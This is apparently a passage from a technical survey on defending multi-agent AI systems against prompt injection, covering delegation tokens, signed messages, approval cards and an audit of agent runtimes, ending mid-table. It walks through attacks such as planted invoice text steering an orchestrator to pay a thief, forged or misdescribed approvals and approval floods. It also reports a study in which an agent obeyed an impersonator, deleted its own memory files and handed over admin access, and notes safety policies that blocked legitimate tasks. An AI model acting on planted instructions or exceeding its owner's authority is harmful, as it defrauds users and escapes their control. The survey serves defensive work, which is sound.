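The orchestrator can write the wrong reference. For example, $VAR3 might be an invoice from Northgate and $VAR4 one from Northgate Catering. An orchestrator that could read the invoices might notice the mistake, but this one sees only the references. Trusted code can record the type of each value and refuse an invoice where a tool expects an account number, but it can't tell two invoices apart by type. A description attached to each reference would help, as long as trusted code writes it and leaves out text from strangers, such as an email's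 subject line, which would otherwise enter the orchestrator's context.

Guessing references becomes dangerous when several tasks share one store of values. If the system numbers its references in order, $VAR5 might be a salary report from another user's task. A worker steered by planted text could ask for $VAR5 without having been given that reference. If trusted code returns any value to any worker that names it, the code becomes a confused deputy, using its own access to give the worker data it shouldn't have.

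The solution is to keep a separate list of references for each task. When a worker asks for $VAR5, trusted code looks only in the current task's list and checks that this worker may use that value. The code must identify the task and the worker from the connection, because a worker steered by an attacker could write any task number in its message. When the task ends, the code deletes the list. Long random names make references harder to guess, but the checks are still needed because a worker might find a name in a log or an old message.

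Hardy's capabilities give similar protection because a user can pass on only the permissions they have. A text reference imposes this limit only if trusted code checks who is using it. These rules are ordinary access control. None of the experiments described so far measured how often agents confuse references or use one from another task.

### What CaMeLoT can check in advance

Before a plan runs, CaMeLoT can check the source of each value a tool receives, the sequence of steps, and whether a required step happens on every path. For the office assistant, a company could require that no payee comes from an email, that the assistant checks the order before it pays, and that every payment leads to a confirmation. CaMeL's policies can't naturally express the last rule, because they examine one tool call at a time and the confirmation comes later.

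The first of these rules would reject the plan that paid the thief, and the orchestrator could then rewrite the plan to use the supplier records. But CaMeLoT couldn't detect a false record, or a plan that used the wrong supplier's record.

CaMeLoT treats a value as untrusted when it can't tell whether the value is trustworthy, as with a calendar entry whose author is still unknown. This is another way it can reject a safe plan. It leaves checks on who may read a value to CaMeL, because the permitted readers may not be known until the plan runs. Nikolaou and colleagues could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies.

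The researchers also wrote seven rules for an assistant that handles security alerts and one faulty plan for each rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven faulty plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They designed most of the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the test shows the range of rules CaMeLoT can check but not how often real plans break them.

CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the user's request, to catch plans that are safe but leave out something the user wanted. A language model chooses from a fixed set of rule types, and trusted code turns its choices into formal rules. With Claude Haiku 4.5, this method identified exactly the required actions in 85 of 97 AgentDojo tasks. In the other 12, the checker might require a step the user didn't want or miss one they did.

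### Tasks refused or left unfinished

Nikolaou and colleagues also ran CaMeL on those 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. Their results imply that CaMeL completed 49 tasks, refused 26, and ran plans for the other 22 that didn't do what the user had asked. They expect a stronger planning model to produce fewer of these failed plans.

Garby and colleagues measured more directly how much the policies reduce task completion, by running CaMeL with and without them on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

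| System | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL with policies | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Randori | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| Randori without endorsement | No result | 54.2% |

The policies prevented CaMeL from completing almost half of the tasks it could otherwise complete. Randori did much better while tracking labels throughout, but it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, so the comparison with the full version of CaMeL favours Randori. Each figure comes from only 16 tasks, repeated three times, and has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points or more.

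The same experiment provides little evidence of how much the policies help. Even without them, only five of 622 scored attacks on CaMeL succeeded, because keeping strangers' text away from the planner stopped most of the benchmark's attacks. With the policies, none of 588 succeeded. Two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. A benchmark with more false account numbers and fewer planted commands would test the policies better.

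Without endorsement, Randori's completion rate fell by about 10 percentage points with MiMo-v2.5 and 12 with Qwen3.7-plus, although the margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain either drop. The planner decides what to endorse before it sees any outside data, so an attacker can't use that data to make it endorse something new, but it may still endorse a source that an attacker controls.

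A stronger planner should leave fewer tasks unfinished and may avoid some refusals by finding the same information in a trusted source. But the friend's payment details exist only on the website, so the system has to refuse the $50 payment, trust the page, or ask the user.

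## How can a worker check who sent an instruction and what it permits?

The line "the orchestrator has approved this payment" in the payments worker's context may have been written by the orchestrator, another worker, or a stranger whose email some worker quoted in a report. The payments worker's model can't tell which by reading more carefully, because anyone who can write that line can also add a convincing header or a note that the software has already checked the signature.

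Ordinary software has to check the message before the model reads it, and the check has to depend on something an attacker can't produce by writing text. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) applies this principle to a gateway for tool calls. Claiming that the owner approved an action gives a message no authority.

OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software vulnerabilities, includes "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication" in its top ten risks for agentic applications. According to a summary by Palo Alto Networks, attackers can alter messages, replay them or change an agent's goals when messages lack encryption, authentication or a check on their meaning. The list has a separate entry, "Identity and Privilege Abuse", for agents that misuse credentials they inherit. A worker can face either problem without the other, since a genuine message may ask for something its sender has no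 right to request.

### Sender, alteration and permission

The worker's software needs to check who sent a message, whether anyone altered it on the way, and whether the sender may ask for what it contains. It can check the first two by verifying the orchestrator's signature. The mail reader can't produce that signature if it forges an order in the orchestrator's name, and the signature no longer matches if someone changes the account number in a genuine order. But a valid signature wouldn't stop the orchestrator from ordering a payment of $5,000 when the user had allowed $2,000. To catch that, the software needs a record of what the user allowed.

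A signature also protects only the fields it covers. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, describes an easy mistake to make with one method of signing web requests. The signed "request target" normally includes the path on the server but not the server's name, so developers have to add the name separately if they want to protect it.

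An encrypted connection can identify the program at the other end, but company networks often route messages through proxies that end the sender's connection and open a new one to the recipient. The payments worker would then learn only that the message came from the proxy. A signature on the message itself still identifies the orchestrator.

### One payment, field by field

A delegation token is a signed statement that lets a worker do a stated, limited thing on a user's behalf. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, proposed a format for such tokens in March 2026, the Agent Identity Protocol, in which each agent adds a signed block to the token it received. In the office assistant, suppose the user asks at 10:00 for the week's supplier invoices to be processed. A token with two blocks might look like this:

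| Field | First block, from user to orchestrator | Second block, from orchestrator to payments worker |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The user, through the company's sign-in system | The orchestrator |
| Recipient | The orchestrator | The payments worker |
| Permitted action | Read mail, check orders, pay suppliers in the company's records, send confirmations | Pay Northgate at its recorded account |
| Limit | $2,000 | $500 |
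| Expiry | 10:30 | 10:10 |
| Purpose | Process the week's supplier invoices | Pay Northgate's invoice |

The payments worker sends this token with its payment order to a gateway in front of the bank, which makes the following checks:

1. It checks the signature on the first block with the sign-in system's public key. The company installed that key beforehand, because an attacker could send a forged token together with a key that matches it.
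2. It checks that the first block's recipient, the orchestrator, signed the second block.
3. It checks that the request comes from the second block's recipient, the payments worker, which has to prove its identity with a key of its own.
4. It compares the blocks. Northgate is one of the recorded suppliers, $500 is less than $2,000, and 10:10 is before 10:30.
5. It compares the order with the second block. A $500 payment to Northgate's recorded account at 10:04 passes.

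Without the third check, anyone who copied the token from a log could use it. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, built a broker that makes this check on every call. They found that the check is only as strong as the proof of identity behind it, so an attacker who could present the worker's own identity could also use its stolen token. The token doesn't satisfy the company's separate rule that a person must agree to each payment.

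### Why authority can only shrink

The orchestrator can narrow the permissions it received from the user before passing them to the payments worker, but it can't expand them. If the first block permits a set of actions A₁ up to a limit L₁ until time T₁, the gateway accepts a second block only if A₂ is a subset of A₁, L₂ ≤ L₁ and T₂ ≤ T₁. The same rule applies to every later block, so the last agent in a chain can't have a higher limit or a later expiry than any agent before it. If a steered orchestrator writes a limit of $5,000 into the second block and L₁ is lower, the gateway refuses the token even though the block's signature is valid.

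A worker might instead try to delete a restriction from its token. In Dantuluri and Sundi's broker, every token carries a code computed with a secret that no agent holds, so a token with a restriction removed fails the check.

*AgentCap* (2026) adds explicit rules for which types of agent may delegate to which others. A delegation without a matching rule is invalid, and each rule sets a maximum depth for the delegation chain. The office assistant could have a rule that lets the orchestrator delegate to the payments worker, but no rule for the mail reader. The gateway would then reject a payment token from the mail reader even if the token's signature and limits were valid.

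Designs differ in who narrows a token's permissions. In the Agent Identity Protocol, the orchestrator does this by adding a block to the token without contacting anyone, which suits workers that exist for only a few minutes. But Prakash's first version of the protocol has no working way to cancel tokens and relies on them expiring in under an hour. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker issues a new token at every step, so it must be available each time, but it can cancel a token along with every token derived from it. *AgentCap* also checks for cancellation at each step.

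### Who could have forged it?

Since whoever checks a shared-key code could also have produced it, the list of possible forgers depends on how a system distributes its keys.

| Arrangement | Who could have produced a valid message |
|---|---|
| All agents share one key | Any agent's software |
| The orchestrator and payments worker share a key | Either of them |
| Users share keys with the gateway, as in aiAuthZ | The user whose key it is, or the gateway |
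| Only a central broker holds the key | The broker |
| The orchestrator signs with its private key | The orchestrator |

Macaroons are tokens that any holder can restrict further. Prakash points out that a service needs a macaroon's root secret to check it, so every service that can check one can also forge one. Dantuluri and Sundi avoid most of this risk by having a single broker check the tokens, but the workers then can't check them themselves.

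Kodathala chose shared keys for aiAuthZ because they are faster than signatures, but he acknowledges that they provide weaker evidence. If a user denies ordering a payment, the gateway's records can convince the company that runs it. They can't convince an outsider who suspects the gateway of creating the order itself, whereas a signature would.

A signature doesn't prove who sent an instruction if another program can use the sender's private key. In the Agent Identity Protocol, an orchestrator that starts a temporary worker generates that worker's keys, so the orchestrator's software could keep a copy and sign as the worker. Kasselman and colleagues require that the language model never have access to an agent's credentials, because planted text could cause it to reveal them. The software around the model should do the signing.

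### What current protocols leave to developers

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a standard for communication between agents. Google published it in April 2025, and more than 150 organisations support it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file with its name, skills and address. *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* explains that version 1.0 adds a way to verify signatures on these cards. However, both signing and the field that lists how callers must prove their identity are optional, according to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*.

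A valid signature on an agent's card shows that the holder of a particular key signed the description of the agent. It doesn't show that a later message came from that agent, or that the agent may order a payment. According to Lin (2026), in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, operators still have to check callers' credentials, choose which cards to trust, and restrict which outside agents their own agents can reach.

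The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools. Its authorization rules build on OAuth, which gives a program limited access to a user's account through a token, so the user doesn't have to share a password. Under the MCP rules dated 28 July 2026, which Dantuluri and Sundi analysed, each token must name the server it is for, so a token for the company's calendar won't work at its payments server. The server checks the token without involving the model. The rules do not require an agent to narrow its authority when it delegates to another, and they provide no record of the agents a task has passed through. Dantuluri and Sundi's tables are inconsistent on whether MCP partly covers revocation and audit records.

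OAuth token exchange lets a program swap one token for another that it can use on someone's behalf. The orchestrator could exchange the user's token for a narrower one for the payments worker, but only the authorization server can narrow it. Prakash writes that the new token has no record of the original chain of authority, while Dantuluri and Sundi say it records the chain. Dantuluri and Sundi were assessing what the standard can do, so developers should check the tokens their own server issues. In their reading, token exchange also doesn't tie a token to its holder or provide a way to cancel it.

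| | What it provides | What the developer has to add |
|---|---|---|
| A2A 1.0 | A description of each agent, with an optional signature | Checks on callers, and rules for what each may request |
| MCP authorization | A token for one server, which that server checks | Narrowing between agents, and a record of the chain |
| OAuth token exchange | A new token for acting on someone's behalf | A narrower request, a tie to the worker, and cancellation |

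Popular development frameworks don't fill these gaps by default. Dantuluri and Sundi ran an attack scenario on LangGraph, with a script in place of the model, and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three limited an agent to the authority it had been given, and none is presented as an authorization system. Both researchers work at VotalAI, which sells a gateway that enforces such limits, but anyone can check their finding against the frameworks' public code.

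### The IETF draft

Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, describe how to combine existing protocols. In their design, each agent has one identifier and short-lived credentials tied to it. Fixed API keys are unsuitable because they work for anyone who has them. A tool that calls another service should exchange the token it received for a new one rather than forward it.

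The draft also recommends transaction tokens for services that work together on one request. Each token includes details of the transaction, such as the amount, and is valid only for those details. A thief who found a token in a log could not use it for a larger payment.

Prakash criticised the first version, from March 2026, because its authorization section was only a placeholder. The July version has a detailed one. A working group on software identity has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own draft, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, according to the original draft's IETF page, last updated on 9 September 2026. Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the text, which is not yet a standard and could still change considerably.

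Delegation between companies is less settled. In an individual's draft, *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, Reece (2026) argues that existing tokens were meant for one organisation and a few steps, and can't adequately limit or verify authority that agents keep passing on. If Northgate had its own payment agent, the office assistant's gateway would need a reason to trust the keys of Northgate's sign-in system.

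### Tests of the proposals

Prakash tested the Agent Identity Protocol with 100 attempts at each of six attacks. The attacks used a tool outside the token's permissions, delegated too many times, presented an expired token, used the wrong key, altered a token, or left out the purpose of a delegation. The protocol rejected all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six attacks, but not the excessive delegation or the missing purpose.

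These tests show that the software follows its own rules. Repeating a fixed check 100 times adds little evidence, and a dishonest agent could get past the rule about purposes by inventing a purpose. Prakash also timed ten delegations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, in which the protocol added about 2.4 milliseconds to a total of 2.7 seconds. Everything ran on one computer, so the results are weak evidence of how the protocol would perform on a busy network, but the checks clearly take little time.

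Dantuluri and Sundi measured how many actions a captured worker could perform in 2,000 generated scenarios, set in a simulated company with 8,100 possible actions. The worker could perform all of them when every agent shared one broad credential, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. The size of this reduction depends on how small the researchers made the tasks and how large they made the company. The broker also rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens, as any sound authentication code would.

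Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, makes it less important to know which agent sent a message. The user's software attaches an authentication code, computed with a shared key, to each message. The code covers the user's identity, the session, a digest of the text, a nonce and the time. Every later tool call must include the identifier of the latest verified message, and the gateway checks the call against that user's permissions. If one worker falsely tells another that the owner has approved something, the resulting call still has only the permissions of the user who sent the latest verified message.

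Kodathala tested whether 15 models could resist attacks without such a gateway. He adapted eight scenarios from *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to manipulate live agents, and ran each scenario five times. He counted a scenario as refused only if the model never attempted the dangerous call. Claude Fable 5 refused all eight, Claude Opus 4.8 refused four, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash refused three each. With the gateway, no dangerous call succeeded on any model. Kodathala acknowledges that this result was certain in advance, because he gave the caller a role that the gateway's rules barred from using the relevant tools.

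A comparison of the gateway's parts is more informative. Kodathala applied three sets of rules to nine cases from the same study:

| Rules | Cases blocked, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Verified user identity and limits on each call | 9 |
| Limits on each call, without verified identity | 4 |
| Delegation tokens without limits on the details of each call | 0 |

The second set missed the five cases in which an outsider posed as the owner and used a tool the owner legitimately needs. Kodathala tested his own simplified version of Prakash's protocol, and Prakash's design leaves checking details such as web addresses to a separate policy, so the zero is not a fair score for the protocol. The result does show why a worker's software should compare the order itself with the token, as in the fifth check on the Northgate payment.

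### When a steered orchestrator signs

When an attacker steers the orchestrator, its orders still carry a valid signature, so none of these checks on the sender stops them. In Kodathala's test on the AgentDojo banking tasks, verifying identity made no difference because the injected instructions ran under the user's own identity. Across 20 attacks on each of two models, the gateway blocked seven calls that served the attacker, but Kodathala credits the gateway's list of known payees for those blocks. Neither model completed an attack even without the gateway.

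Even when an order's signature is valid, trusted code can check the order against the user's task and the token's limits before accepting it. If the user asks only for a list of the week's invoices, the first block of the token needs no permission to pay anyone. Without that permission, the gateway will reject every payment order a steered orchestrator signs. When the task includes payments, the gateway can still reject an unknown payee or an amount above the limit.

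This works only if someone has turned the user's words into suitable permissions. Kasselman and colleagues expect this to happen in a planning step before the agent requests access, but their draft leaves the method out of scope. *CAPMAS* (2026) proposes a system that derives limited permissions from a plain-language request and passes them on with macaroons. Any such system should set the permissions before the orchestrator reads untrusted content, or an invoice could influence the limits meant to contain it. But the total of the week's invoices isn't known at that stage, so the user has to guess a ceiling and will probably guess high.

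An attacker can still cause harm within the limits of a permission. Dantuluri and Sundi report that their broker blocks confused-deputy attacks, but it guarantees only that an agent can't exceed the authority it received. If a false reminder leads the orchestrator to pay Northgate another $500, the money still goes to the permitted payee and the total stays within the $2,000 limit. Prakash likewise says his protocol can't prevent harmful use of permitted tools.

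Limiting each call also doesn't necessarily limit the total. The budget in Prakash's tokens applies to each token separately, and the verifier keeps no running total. Under a $2,000 ceiling, a steered orchestrator could issue five tokens for $1,500 each, and every one would pass. Prakash leaves tracking the total to the system that runs the agents, so the office assistant's gateway would have to record what it had already paid under the user's authorisation.

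The comparison may also miss the data sent with an action. A token that lets the sender email Northgate restricts the recipient, but unless the gateway also tracks labels on the data, the email could include staff salaries. Stricter rules can catch more, but they can also block legitimate actions. In the banking test, the list of known payees blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 100% to 80% on both models.

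Finally, the gateway can compare only the calls that reach it. In Kodathala's trials with two agent platforms, the model had access to the platform's built-in tools as well as those behind the gateway. It used the built-in tools to carry out the sensitive action, so the gateway never received a request. He recommends disabling the duplicate tools, blocking every network route except the one through the gateway, and keeping passwords on the gateway alone. In the office assistant, the payments worker's own software could then not access the bank login, and the worker could pay a supplier only through the gateway.

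## What must an approval guarantee, and where do real ones fall short?

A delegation token doesn't show that anyone agreed to a particular payment. If a steered orchestrator signs its orders properly and stays within its limits, the user's approval may be the last obstacle. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in use as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent is working. The approver is usually a person, but some agents now send the request to another language model.

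*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) proposes a test for whether an approval protects anything. A compromised agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that runs. The paper follows Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, which provided no way to consult a person about one specific call.

Both requirements come from older systems. A website that asks for a password and a code from the user's phone is safer only if a thief who gets one doesn't automatically get the other. If the user types both into the same fake page, the code gives no protection against that thief. The other requirement resembles a 2018 European payment rule, under which the authentication code for a remote payment must depend on the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and changing either must invalidate the code.

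### Seven properties of a sound approval

Kodathala and colleagues divide their test into seven properties. Some concern the approval card, the description of the proposed action that the approver reads before deciding.

| Property | What it requires | In the case of the $500 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Independence from the agent | No agent can read, forge, answer or reuse the approval, or tamper with what the approver sees | The orchestrator can't press the approve button |
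| Binding | The approval is valid for one exact action | A different account number makes it invalid |
| Single use | The approval expires and lets the action run at most once | Northgate receives $500 once |
| Trusted display | Trusted code writes the card from the action itself, and different actions never produce the same card | The card shows the account that will really receive the money |
| Verifiable record | An outsider can check that the user's device signed this approval | The company can prove to its bank which payment the device signed for |
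| Limited scope | A standing permission covers only what the user agreed to, for a fixed time and number of uses | Permission for similar payments to Northgate doesn't extend to another supplier |
| Resistance to floods | The system limits how many requests an agent can make | The orchestrator can't keep asking until the user gives in |

Whether an approval is independent of the agent depends on where the approval happens. A secret key stored on the agent's machine would count as a separate factor for a person logging in to a website, but it gives no independence from an agent that can reach the key. Independence also depends on who can register the device that approves payments. If the system accepts whichever device registers first, a compromised agent could register its own device and approve its own orders.

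The signature in a verifiable record proves that the user's device signed a digest of the payment, but not that the user saw a card matching that digest. The part of the device that signs doesn't display what it is signing, so the match depends on the software that displayed the card.

Suppose the user approves a payment of $500 to "Northgate's recorded account", and someone edits the supplier record before the payment runs. The payment order is word for word the one the user approved, but the money goes to a different account. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this stale consent and argues that people should approve the effect of a tool call instead of the call. In the office assistant, the approval should therefore contain the account number. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) notes that an approval token covering the user, the tool, its arguments and the scope has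 a similar gap, because it can't reveal a substitution that leaves all of those fields unchanged.

### Forged approvals

In the simplest design, the orchestrator asks in the chat whether it should pay the invoice, and the user types "yes". This approval is not independent, because the orchestrator writes the question and anyone who can post in the conversation can answer it. A steered orchestrator could answer its own question and pay the $500 on a forged approval.

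A typed confirmation can be sound. In *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), a design for customer-service agents, trusted code writes the text that the user confirms. Only an exact reply to that text counts as approval, and the system treats anything else as ordinary conversation. The design also separates information from permission. After a customer explains why they want to cancel an order, the system still has to show them the cancellation and ask whether to go ahead. For the office assistant, the user's reply would also have to reach trusted code without passing through any of the agents.

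*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week experiment in manipulating live agents that judged for themselves whose permission counted. Kodathala took his test scenarios for aiAuthZ from this experiment. The agents ran on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and had email accounts, a command line and access to Discord, a chat service. Each agent had an owner with authority over it.

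One researcher changed their Discord display name to that of the owner of an agent called Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID had not changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange. There it accepted the name as proof of identity, deleted the files that held its memory and configuration, and handed over administrative access. After the two weeks ended, a researcher used the same disguise to have Ash send a false accusation against a named person to its entire mailing list.

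In another case, Ash did ask for confirmation twice before it reset its email software. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who wasn't the owner. The second confirmation added no protection because Ash never checked who was answering.

Two agents on Claude Opus 4.6 did better, though partly by luck. A researcher emailed them, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly refused to believe it. They then asked the owner's Discord account to confirm that it was genuine, and it did, but a thief using the account would have given the same answer. The agents also took each other's agreement as further evidence, although both were relying on the same Discord account.

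Shapira and colleagues looked for individual failures and did not estimate how often they occur. The agents were early prototypes with no restrictions on their tools, so we can infer little from these cases about the failure rate of a carefully configured product. The cases do show that an agent can apply a sound check in one conversation and skip it in the next. Checking the permanent ID in every channel would have stopped the person who borrowed the owner's name, but not someone who had taken over the owner's real account.

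### Real approvals for a false description

Suppose the company moves the approval to the user's phone, out of the agents' reach, but the orchestrator still writes the card. This design lacks a trusted display. A steered orchestrator orders a payment to a thief's account and describes it on the card as the $500 for Northgate's invoice. The user approves it because they are expecting that invoice. The approval is genuine, and if the gateway binds it to the order it received, the thief still gets the money because that order already names the thief's account.

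Kodathala and colleagues cite public reports of such failures in released products, where users approved a misleading description or the product ran a different action from the one they had approved.

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, gives a name to what these approvals lack: consent integrity. Weng adapts the idea from digital signatures, where the text on the signer's screen has to match the text that the signature covers. A system has consent integrity if it meets four conditions for every consequential action:

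1. Trusted code works out what to show the person from the real action, without relying on the agent's account of it.
2. The display includes every fact that matters for security, such as where data will go or what the action will permanently destroy, even if the agent has tried to disguise it.
3. The display and the person's answer use a channel that the agent can't draw on, cover up or answer.
4. No other action runs under that approval.

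These conditions cover trusted display, binding and part of independence, and are narrower than the seven properties. For example, the fourth condition, as Weng words it, would still allow the same payment to run twice.

Coding agents can't fully meet the second condition, because no software can work out in advance what every command or program will do. Weng therefore defines a weaker version, which depends on the software that analyses each action. If that software can't explain an action, the card has to show this instead of presenting the action as safe.

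Weng tested a prototype on two public collections of commands. It flagged 90.0% of the 1,330 commands in the first, which misuse ordinary Unix programs. The rest got through without a warning, always because they used a program on the prototype's list of trusted tools. The second collection contained 28,798 examples of normal use, and the prototype marked 87.0% of them as impossible to inspect, mostly because the program wasn't on the list. A longer list would let more harmful commands through, and a shorter one would interrupt users even more often. Weng describes this trade-off as unavoidable for this kind of checker.

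These results cover one part of a defence. Weng built the software that analyses actions, writes the card and binds the approval, but assumed that the agent could not bypass it and that the channel to the user was secure. No commercial agents or human approvers took part. The office assistant's problem is also easier than a coding agent's, because a payment order already has the payee, account and amount in readable fields, which trusted code can copy to the card with little interpretation.

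Even a truthful approval card can lead to a bad decision if the user compares it only with a forged invoice. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that the information a person needs may not be in the action. A card for the $500 payment would be more useful if it also showed that the account number differs from the one in the supplier records, or that the company has already paid this invoice.

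### Real approvals spent on another action

A one-time code from an app on the user's phone does not bind the approval to a particular payment. The code would be the same whatever the user was approving. If the user types the six digits into the chat to approve the Northgate payment, a steered orchestrator can attach them to an order for the thief's account, and the bank's software will accept it. The code also leaves no record that an outsider could use to find out which payment the user meant. It may expire within a minute and work only once, but the orchestrator can still use it for the wrong payment within those limits.

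Approving a whole session is weaker still. The user agrees at the start to have the week's invoices processed, perhaps with a secure key on their phone, and the system then allows every payment until the session ends. The approval names no payee or amount and covers repeated payments, so a steered orchestrator can use it to pay someone else, or to pay Northgate its $500 twice. This design lacks both binding and single use, however securely the user approved the session. The limits in the delegation token would still apply, so in the earlier example each payment would have to go to a recorded supplier and stay within the token's ceiling.

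Session approvals understandably appeal to users because they reduce the number of requests. Wang and colleagues describe a coding task, reorganising a program's login code, that can produce dozens of requests, one for each file change or command. Users who get that many start to click without reading. To avoid the requests, they usually click "always allow" or grant permission for the whole session. Wang and colleagues found that these permissions only grow, because the products have no systematic way to narrow them.

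Limited scope offers a compromise. A user who expects several invoices from Northgate could approve up to three payments to Northgate's account, of up to $500 each, until Friday. As Kodathala and colleagues define it, such a permission fixes every detail of the action except those the user has explicitly left open, and each open detail needs a limit. The payments could therefore vary in amount up to $500, but would all have to go to the same account number.

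### An audit of ten agent runtimes

Developers rarely build the approval step from scratch. They usually use an agent runtime, the software that runs a model, carries out its tool calls and can pause for a decision. Kodathala and colleagues audited how ten runtimes handle that pause. They wrote one test program for each runtime and replaced the language model with a simple stand-in, so that the results reflect the runtime and not variation in a model's behaviour.

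The study ran probes on nine runtimes. It assessed a tenth, OpenClaw, only by reading its released code, because OpenClaw's main loop needs a real model. The results table has twelve rows because CrewAI and AutoGen each have two approval features. The smolagents row is empty because that runtime has no built-in approval. The study didn't test Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor, which are proprietary.

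The binding test checked whether the action could change between approval and execution. A runtime failed if anyone able to call its documented function for resuming a paused task could change what ran. It passed partially if it prevented this but someone with access to its stored data could still change the action. Edits the approver made before agreeing didn't count as a failure. Binding was measurable in eight rows.

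| Runtime or feature | Result for binding | What happens after approval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Pass | It refuses to continue if the details differ from the approved ones |
| AutoGen, approval of code | Pass | It runs exactly the code that the approver saw |
| MCP Python SDK | Pass | The details stay on the tool's server |
| Google ADK | Partial | It resists mismatched confirmations, but not changes to the stored session |
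| LangGraph | Fail | It uses whatever details the saved task contains when it resumes |
| Agno | Fail | It does the same as LangGraph |
| Pydantic AI | Fail | It takes the details from a message history that the caller supplies |
| CrewAI, approval before a tool call | Fail, low severity | A later step can change what an earlier step approved |

The researchers repeated the Agno probe on three releases, including the newest they tested, and Agno failed on binding in all three. In five rows, the single-use guarantee for approvals also had a weakness that appears when a saved task returns to an earlier state.

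Whether a stranger's invoice could redirect a payment through one of these four failures depends on the product built on the runtime. The attacker also needs access to the function that resumes the task, the task's message history or a later processing step. In the office assistant, that access would depend on whether any worker can reach one of them. A developer can prevent some of these substitutions by allowing only a trusted service to resume a task.

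In the seven cases where the researchers could measure floods of approval requests, no runtime limited how many could be pending. In the five runtimes with a built-in pause, a single model turn produced 20 requests at once. Developers have to add their own limit to keep a steered orchestrator from wearing the user down with requests.

The findings on display and records are weaker evidence because the researchers reached them by reading code and documentation. By that reading, no runtime produces an approval record that a third party can verify. The runtimes store a decision as an unsigned value, often a plain yes or no, so anyone who can edit the stored data can change the record of who approved what. Runtimes that handle an action's details as separate fields leave the approval card to the developer. Only OpenClaw comes with a card that reveals invisible characters and limits the length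 of the text. All the judgements on OpenClaw also come from reading. The audit contains 32 such judgements in total, and the researchers exclude them from their counts.

They separately tested display in MCP, whose software had passed the binding test. MCP lets a tool's server send the user a form with a question, and the software forwards the server's wording unchanged. Two different payments, one of 10 and one of 10,000 to another account, produced identical forms, and each payment ran after the form was accepted. The server had protected each payment's details from alteration, but an approver could not tell from the form which payment they were accepting. MCP's specification already tells developers to handle sensitive requests by another method, which opens a web address.

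The researchers didn't measure independence in the same way. They assume that a compromised agent controls the whole process it runs in, so any approval function inside that process fails by definition. That suits an agent that can run code on its own machine. It is a strict test for the office assistant's orchestrator, because a planted instruction normally changes what a model writes without giving the attacker control over the surrounding software. The audit didn't check whether approvals were limited in scope.

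Kodathala and colleagues also designed their own defence around the same seven properties, so it is unsurprising that runtimes built for other purposes fall short of them. But the probes are public, so anyone can rerun them. The researchers acknowledge that they tested each runtime's documented feature, not everything a careful developer might add. For example, a team using LangGraph could store a digest of the $500 order when the user approves it, then have trusted code compare that digest with the order about to run.

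## How can an approval be tied to one exact action?

To tie an approval to the $500 payment, trusted code has to write the payment in a form that never varies, and the approver's device has to sign a digest of it. Several teams published designs of this kind in 2026. Kodathala and colleagues built one, a gateway called Agent Step-Up (ASU) that uses no new cryptography. They evaluated it with proofs, scripted attacks and language models acting as approvers.

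### From the order to the signature

In the office assistant, an ASU gateway would run on a separate computer that none of the agents can control. The user would register a passkey in advance, which is a private signing key that their phone uses only after they unlock it. The payment then takes eight steps:

1. The payments worker sends the gateway an order to pay Northgate $500.
2. The gateway rewrites the order in a standard form.
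3. It computes the digest of that form and stores both.
4. It checks its rules, which allow the order, forbid it or require approval. If the order needs approval, the worker receives only an identifier for the pending request.
5. The gateway builds the approval card from the stored order and shows it on the user's phone, without passing it through any agent.
6. The user reads the card and approves, and the phone signs a value that depends on the digest.
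7. The gateway checks the signature with the user's public key.
8. When the worker asks again, quoting the identifier, the gateway runs the order it stored.

The standard form is necessary because two programs can write the same order differently. One might put the amount before the payee, for example, and the two versions would have different digests. ASU uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), a published standard that fixes details such as the order of the fields. A simplified version of the Northgate order might look like this:

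```
{"account":"40718822","amount_cents":50000,"currency":"USD","payee":"Northgate","tool":"pay_supplier"}
```

ASU's own version also records the user, the session, the agent and an expiry time. The gateway tidies individual values too, for instance by putting email addresses in lower case, and it rejects any field that the tool's definition doesn't list. If Canon stands for this whole rewriting step and H for the hash function SHA-256, the digest is

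h = H(Canon(call))

The phone's signature covers a challenge, c, which combines the digest with four other fields:

c = H(JCS({tag, h, approval identifier, nonce, grant digest}))

| Field | Value for the Northgate payment | Why the challenge includes it |
|---|---|---|
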